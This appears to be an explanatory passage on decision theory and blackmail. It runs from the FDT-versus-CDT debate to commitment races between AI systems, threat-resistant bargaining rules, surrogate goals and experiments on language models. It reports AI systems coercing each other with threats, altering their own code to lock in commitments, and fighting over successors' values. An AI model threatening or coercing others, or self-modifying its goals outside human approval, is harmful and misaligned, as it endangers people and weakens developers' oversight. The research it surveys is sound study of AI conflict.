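Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer to the related charge that FDT agents imagine they can control the past. They point out that a CDT agent in a deterministic world can perform only one act, yet it decides by imagining several. If that is legitimate, imagining different outputs of one's decision procedure should be too. But this doesn't fully meet Schwarz's objection, because a CDT agent doesn't yet know which imagined act it will perform, whereas the FDT agent already has a letter that probably doesn't exist in the world it prefers.

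Another reply is that the target may not know whether the letter is real. The blackmailer has to calculate what the target would do on seeing a letter, and perhaps the target exists only in that calculation. A reader raised this with Schwarz, who was sure of not being hypothetical and so was not persuaded.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) makes a more careful argument of this kind about Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can no longer affect what they contain. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that the simulation, if conscious, could not tell that it was a simulation. The simulation's choice would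 cause the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so even a CDT agent, who might be the simulation, should then take only that box.

The argument works less well for blackmail. Suppose a CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real target or the simulation, and cares about the real target's money either way. If it expects its counterpart to pay, refusing saves $1,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses an extra $999,000 if the agent is real, so it should pay. If it is sure that it and its counterpart would both refuse, it can infer that only a simulation would see the letter, so it should refuse. Either expectation confirms itself, so a CDT agent that expects to pay has no reason to stop just because it might be a simulation.

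### The $1 demand

If ruin in Schwarz's example is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the break-even formula implies that an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A blackmailer who wrongly threatens one in a thousand is still very reliable, but refusing would then cost $1,000 on average, so the agent would pay.

A reader named James made this point in a 2022 comment on Schwarz's post. Schwarz agreed that FDT might recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer was, but replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough that an FDT agent would refuse. Other critics stipulate the accuracy they need. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn defends FDT against a case in which the chance of the blackmailer threatening someone who would refuse is one in a googol, or 10^100.

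Nobody can predict people that well, so in practice an FDT agent would almost certainly pay a one-off demand for $1. The disagreement in principle remains, because if the blackmailer really were that accurate, an FDT agent who received the letter would accept ruin to save a dollar, even though it was certain that refusing would bring no benefit from then on.

### Which agents do better?

The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up better off. Schwarz objects that this depends on whom one compares. Imagine a million targets and a blackmailer who threatens everyone who would pay, but only 0.01% of those who would refuse:

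| | Everyone would pay | Everyone would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets who receive a threat | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Loss to each of them | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss | $1 billion | $100 million |

Refusing saves the population $900 million. But among people who have received a letter, refusers do a thousand times worse than payers. American and British hostages were in much the same position as the 100 refusers, except that someone else had chosen the policy for them.

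Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents may do better than selfish CDT agents over a lifetime, but thinks a fairer test is how well each theory handles a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Schwarz also points out that somebody could punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents, and then FDT agents would do worse even over a lifetime.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call that an unfair problem, because the outcome depends on the agent's theory and not just on its behaviour. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, though they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition would favour FDT. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is also unfair, since the result depends on what is already in the box.

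Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on all sides claim one theory outperforms another without saying what good performance is. Sjölander suggests imagining that someone enforces a theory across a whole population, for example through education, and measuring how people fare. A standard like this judges a theory by the total loss, which is lower for refusal in the table. It is a sensible standard for someone designing an agent or setting a policy. But someone who has already received a letter can reasonably ask why it should govern a choice that will not affect the other 999,999 people.

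### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz's most technical objection is about the hypothetical worlds FDT relies on. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it in fact outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the blackmailer sends a letter and that she doesn't. FDT therefore needs a rule for what would change and what would stay the same. Without one, we can't determine, for example, whether an agent that paid this blackmailer would also pay a slightly different one.

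Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that no full theory of such suppositions exists, but say that FDT's recommendations are clear in the cases they discuss. That seems right for Mechanical Blackmail, where the case description specifies how the prediction varies with the target's choice. The recommendation is less clear when a human threatener relies on a rough impression of the target. To estimate *r* and *q*, the target would have to know how much that impression depends on the target's actual reasoning, and FDT doesn't yet provide a way to work this out.

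Schwarz's own way around the difficulty is for the agent to suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays", which may be false but isn't impossible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers another, describing agents that treat their own choices as evidence about other agents that work similarly. It presents this as capturing some of FDT's core intuitions without impossible suppositions. But the framework is a form of EDT, so while it may explain why an agent would cooperate with its copy, an agent that has already taken the letter into account would still have EDT's reason to pay.

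### Pride and commitment

Schwarz also argues that deterrence doesn't require a new decision theory. If a target would mind the humiliation of giving in to a blackmailer more than losing $999,000, refusing is the better act by CDT's standard, and a blackmailer who knows this will look elsewhere. Pride works like the forfeit in Schelling's house example, except that the target doesn't need a third party to collect it. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people such motives for this sort of reason.

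James objected that this confuses goals with strategies, since the target wanted to keep the money and now has to want revenge as well. In practice, a target with a fixed level of pride also refuses someone who threatens everybody without predicting how they will respond, and so suffers the full harm without having deterred anyone. An FDT agent would pay in that case. Still, a blackmailer can probably recognise a vengeful person more easily than a follower of FDT.

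Some people sympathetic to FDT would settle the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of choice. Almost everyone agrees that it would be good to have committed to refusing before the blackmailer made her prediction. A person could therefore make one general commitment now, to act as it would have been best to have committed to act. Refusing the blackmailer would then mean keeping that commitment, and defenders of this view could concede to Schwarz that paying is the better choice once the letter has arrived. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles earlier proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

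This version is easier to accept, but it requires more of the target beforehand. The target has to keep the commitment even when doing so means ruin, and a private resolution is easier to break than a bet with a third party. The target also has to make the commitment before the prediction. Someone who first hears of the idea after receiving the letter has no commitment to keep and, on this view, should pay, whereas under FDT they should still refuse.

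## Would refusal protect AI systems that bargain with each other?

An FDT agent refuses to pay in Mechanical Blackmail, but it would pay a blackmailer who threatened everyone, including those who would refuse. A threatener can therefore gain by committing to make threats regardless of the target's policy, just as a target can gain by committing to refuse.

The table uses the numbers from the earlier examples. The threatener loses 1 by making the threat and another 5 by carrying it out. The target gives the threatener 10 if it pays and loses 50 if the threat is carried out.

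| Who has committed | What happens | Threatener | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the target | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Only the threatener | The target pays | +9 | −10 |
| Both | The threatener does the harm | −6 | −50 |

Each side would like to be the only one committed to not backing down. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

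Both sides can end up in the last row by acting sensibly on their beliefs. A threatener who thinks 30% of targets have committed to refuse expects to gain 4.5 by committing to threaten. A target who thinks committing to refuse will prevent 90% of threats expects to lose 5 instead of 10. If these two meet, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences will hurry to commit before others do. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat it learns about in time, so it does better if others learn about its commitments first. The order that matters is the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may work out that the opponent has already committed, which gives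 it a reason to submit, so agents are under pressure to commit before they have thought very far.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. Both define bullying as demanding more than a fair share, but use different standard formulas to calculate it. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Kokotajlo does not present this as the likely outcome, but thinks AI systems could get into such conflicts more easily than people because they could bind themselves by altering their own code.

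The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but that would give the other a reason to demand more.

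Taking away agents' ability to commit would also have drawbacks, since they need it to make trustworthy agreements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the same ability helps criminals, because ransomware works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. Some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI.

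### Can a target ignore the threatener's commitment?

Some defenders of refusal think capable agents would avoid these races by ignoring any commitment that someone made to influence them. On this view, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled into the road by chance, but not to avoid an opponent who made himself as unresponsive as a boulder because he expected people to swerve. If everyone knew that drivers behaved this way, nobody would gain by making themselves unresponsive.

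This requires the target to tell the two apart, which a threatener has good reason to make difficult. For example, he might send a representative who has no authority to negotiate.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) raises a deeper objection. To avoid being exploited, the target ignores the threatener's commitment, but it expects the threatener to adapt to the target's policy. The threatener can reason in the same way and ignore the target's policy. Two updateless agents that both do this are playing Chicken again, and each will go straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Updatelessness doesn't determine which of them should give way.

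In the example above, two situations are stable. If nearly all targets refuse unconditionally, a threatener loses 6 by committing, so nobody threatens. If nearly all threateners have committed, a target loses 50 by refusing and 10 by giving in, so targets give in. Targets might reach the better situation by cooperating with one another, but threateners may also have advantages, such as choosing when to act. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but doesn't think the usual arguments show this.

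Yudkowsky is more confident. When Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, described updateless agents as afraid to learn about their opponents, Yudkowsky replied in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can respond to any information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which information should affect the agent's actions. An agent that responds to its opponent's behaviour avoids crashes but can be exploited by the opponent, while one that doesn't respond avoids this exploitation but risks a crash. The best balance depends on what opponents the agent expects, so agents with different expectations may choose policies that clash.

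Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As an AI improves at Go, it finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents will be better at finding ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of each other.

### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a compromise between always refusing and always giving in. The target gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better by offering a fair deal.

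The simplest illustration is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 each to be fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 6*p*, which is less than $5 if *p* is below 5/6. So the responder accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, which means the proposer gains nothing by being greedy. The responder still gets about $3.33 on average, compared with nothing from a policy of rejecting every unfair offer. If the offer is only $1, the responder accepts just under 5/9 of the time.

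The same method works in Chicken. Suppose the threatener gets 5 if the target swerves, −100 in a crash and 2 from a fair deal, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the target swerves with probability *s*, going straight is worse for the threatener than the fair deal when

5*s* − 100(1 − *s*) < 2,

which is the same as *s* < 102/105, or about 97%. The target can therefore give in almost every time and still make the threat unprofitable. If the threatener has committed to go straight anyway, they crash about 3% of the time. If the target never swerved, they would crash every time.

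This is the threshold from the first section, from the target's side. With the numbers in the table above, threats are profitable only if the target pays more than 40% of the time, so the target can pay slightly less often than that and still deter them. The compromise is less helpful here than in Chicken. A target facing a committed threatener loses about 34 on average, which is better than the 50 it would lose by refusing but much worse than the 10 it would lose by paying. In general, the more carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, the more often the target can give in and still deter threats.

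The target also needs to know the threatener's payoffs. If the threatener would lose 10 in a crash instead of 100, the target should swerve less than 80% of the time. A target that wrongly believes the loss is 100 and swerves 97% of the time gives the threatener about 4.6 on average, more than twice the value of the fair deal. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much a conflict would hurt them. A target that knows nothing about the payoffs can't calculate a safe probability and has to fall back on refusing.

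The two sides also need roughly the same idea of fairness. If the proposer believes $6 is a fair share, one deal in six will fail, even though neither player is trying to exploit the other. If the proposer believes $9 is fair, four in nine will fail. DiGiovanni doubts that AI systems will all adopt the same standard, because they may have to bargain before they are very capable and may have learned to bargain against different opponents.

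Yudkowsky had earlier proposed that each side follow its ideal deal with a series of fallback offers, each worse for both sides, until their offers meet. Neither side can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. But DiGiovanni points out that an aggressive AI might decline to take part. If it expects its opponent to back down to avoid a damaging fight, it won't want a procedure that makes disagreement less damaging, because the opponent might then demand more.

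### Bargaining rules that do not reward threats

AI systems that could agree in advance on a rule for dividing gains might choose one under which no one benefits from making threats. This is difficult because many rules start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. A party can then gain by making failure worse for the other.

The CoCo value, named after cooperation and competition, shows the problem. It is a rule for games in which players can pay each other. With two players, the first step is to calculate what would happen if each tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The players then choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and split the improvement over that competitive result equally. Suppose one player acquires a free way of doing $1,000 of harm to the other. That player would use it in the competitive stage, so leaving it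 unused counts as a $1,000 improvement. The player receives half of that, $500, so the rule gives players a reason to invent new ways of hurting each other.

The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction) is an attempt to fix this. In a simple case, Bob chooses between several actions and Alice can only pay him. Alice asks Bob to choose the action with the largest total payoff, and pays him just enough to leave him as well off as his own favourite would have.

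For example, suppose Bob's favourite action gives him $41 and Alice nothing, and another gives them $30 each. Alice pays Bob $11 to choose the second, so he ends up with $41 and she with $19. Now suppose that, whichever action he chooses, Bob can also press a button that costs Alice $1,000 and doesn't affect him. His favourite outcome is still worth $41 to him and the largest total is still $60, so Alice still pays him $11.

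| | CoCo: Bob | CoCo: Alice | ROSE: Bob | ROSE: Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the button | $50.50 | $9.50 | $41 | $19 |
| With the button | $550.50 | −$490.50 | $41 | $19 |

When both players can act, the ROSE value considers what would happen if each of them moved first, and averages the results.

The ROSE value's inventor admits that it removes the gain from only one kind of threat, the kind like Bob's button, which does the same damage whatever Alice does. A player can still profit from an action that ruins all of the other player's options except giving in, as the program in Mechanical Blackmail does. The ROSE value does limit the reward for such threats, because the reward depends on what the threatener stands to gain, not on how much harm it could do. A player who can gain $10 by doing $100 of damage gets about $10 for holding back.

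Even a threat-proof rule would protect an agent only if its opponent agreed to the rule. A threatener who expects to get $500 without the rule has little reason to agree to it.

### Limiting the damage when refusal fails

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when threats are made and refused. In 2017, Tobias Baumann suggested giving an AI agent a "surrogate goal", an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats.

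*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent handles his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

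Surrogate goals remove the harm from refused threats but are not meant to reduce the number of threats. Bob's agent gives in as often as before, so Alice has the same reason to threaten.

Alice loses nothing by switching, so she has little reason to resist, but she also has no reason to switch. To give her one, Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. The method can't help against someone who wants to do the harm for its own sake, such as a terrorist seeking publicity, who would get nothing out of a harmless substitute.

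Surrogate goals are an example of what Oesterheld and Conitzer called "safe Pareto improvements" in 2022. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, which avoids one of the main difficulties with sometimes giving in.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes agents that bargain through programs. Each program contains the agent's ordinary strategy and a proposal for what to do if the strategies lead to conflict. If the agents' proposals match, they follow them, and otherwise the conflict goes ahead. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and under their original strategies one of them would set off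 a doomsday device. With matching proposals, they would still fight for control, but without the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, agents would choose to use such programs, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the example at the start of this section, the target would then lose at most 10 from a failed negotiation instead of 50.

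However, making conflict less harmful could encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. An agent that expects this may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats preventing these higher demands as an open problem. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The group thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that the AIs or their developers might rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human is available.

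### Experiments on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in the ordinary version, and to burn its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money to bake pineapple pizzas. They asked each model 20 times per version whether it would give in.

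They compared four methods:

- A prompt that explained the surrogate goal.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on example responses.
- A three-step procedure, in which separate prompts had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation.
- The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to translate.

Fine-tuning came closest to making models treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse.

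A surrogate goal should not affect behaviour when there is no threat, so the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices least, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by more than 10 points when models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers therefore preferred the three-step procedure overall. However, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that they got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

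The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might do better with a simple prompt. The experiment also provides little evidence of how models respond to threats by default, because the researchers changed the instructions to produce more varied and sensible behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers could not have tested the surrogate goal under those conditions.

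Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents. They found that in negotiations over meeting times, breakdowns largely cancelled out the gains from coercion. This fits the idea that threats are less profitable when targets sometimes refuse. But neither experiment let a threatener learn that a target refuses and decide to leave it alone, so neither shows whether refusal would deter AI systems from making threats.
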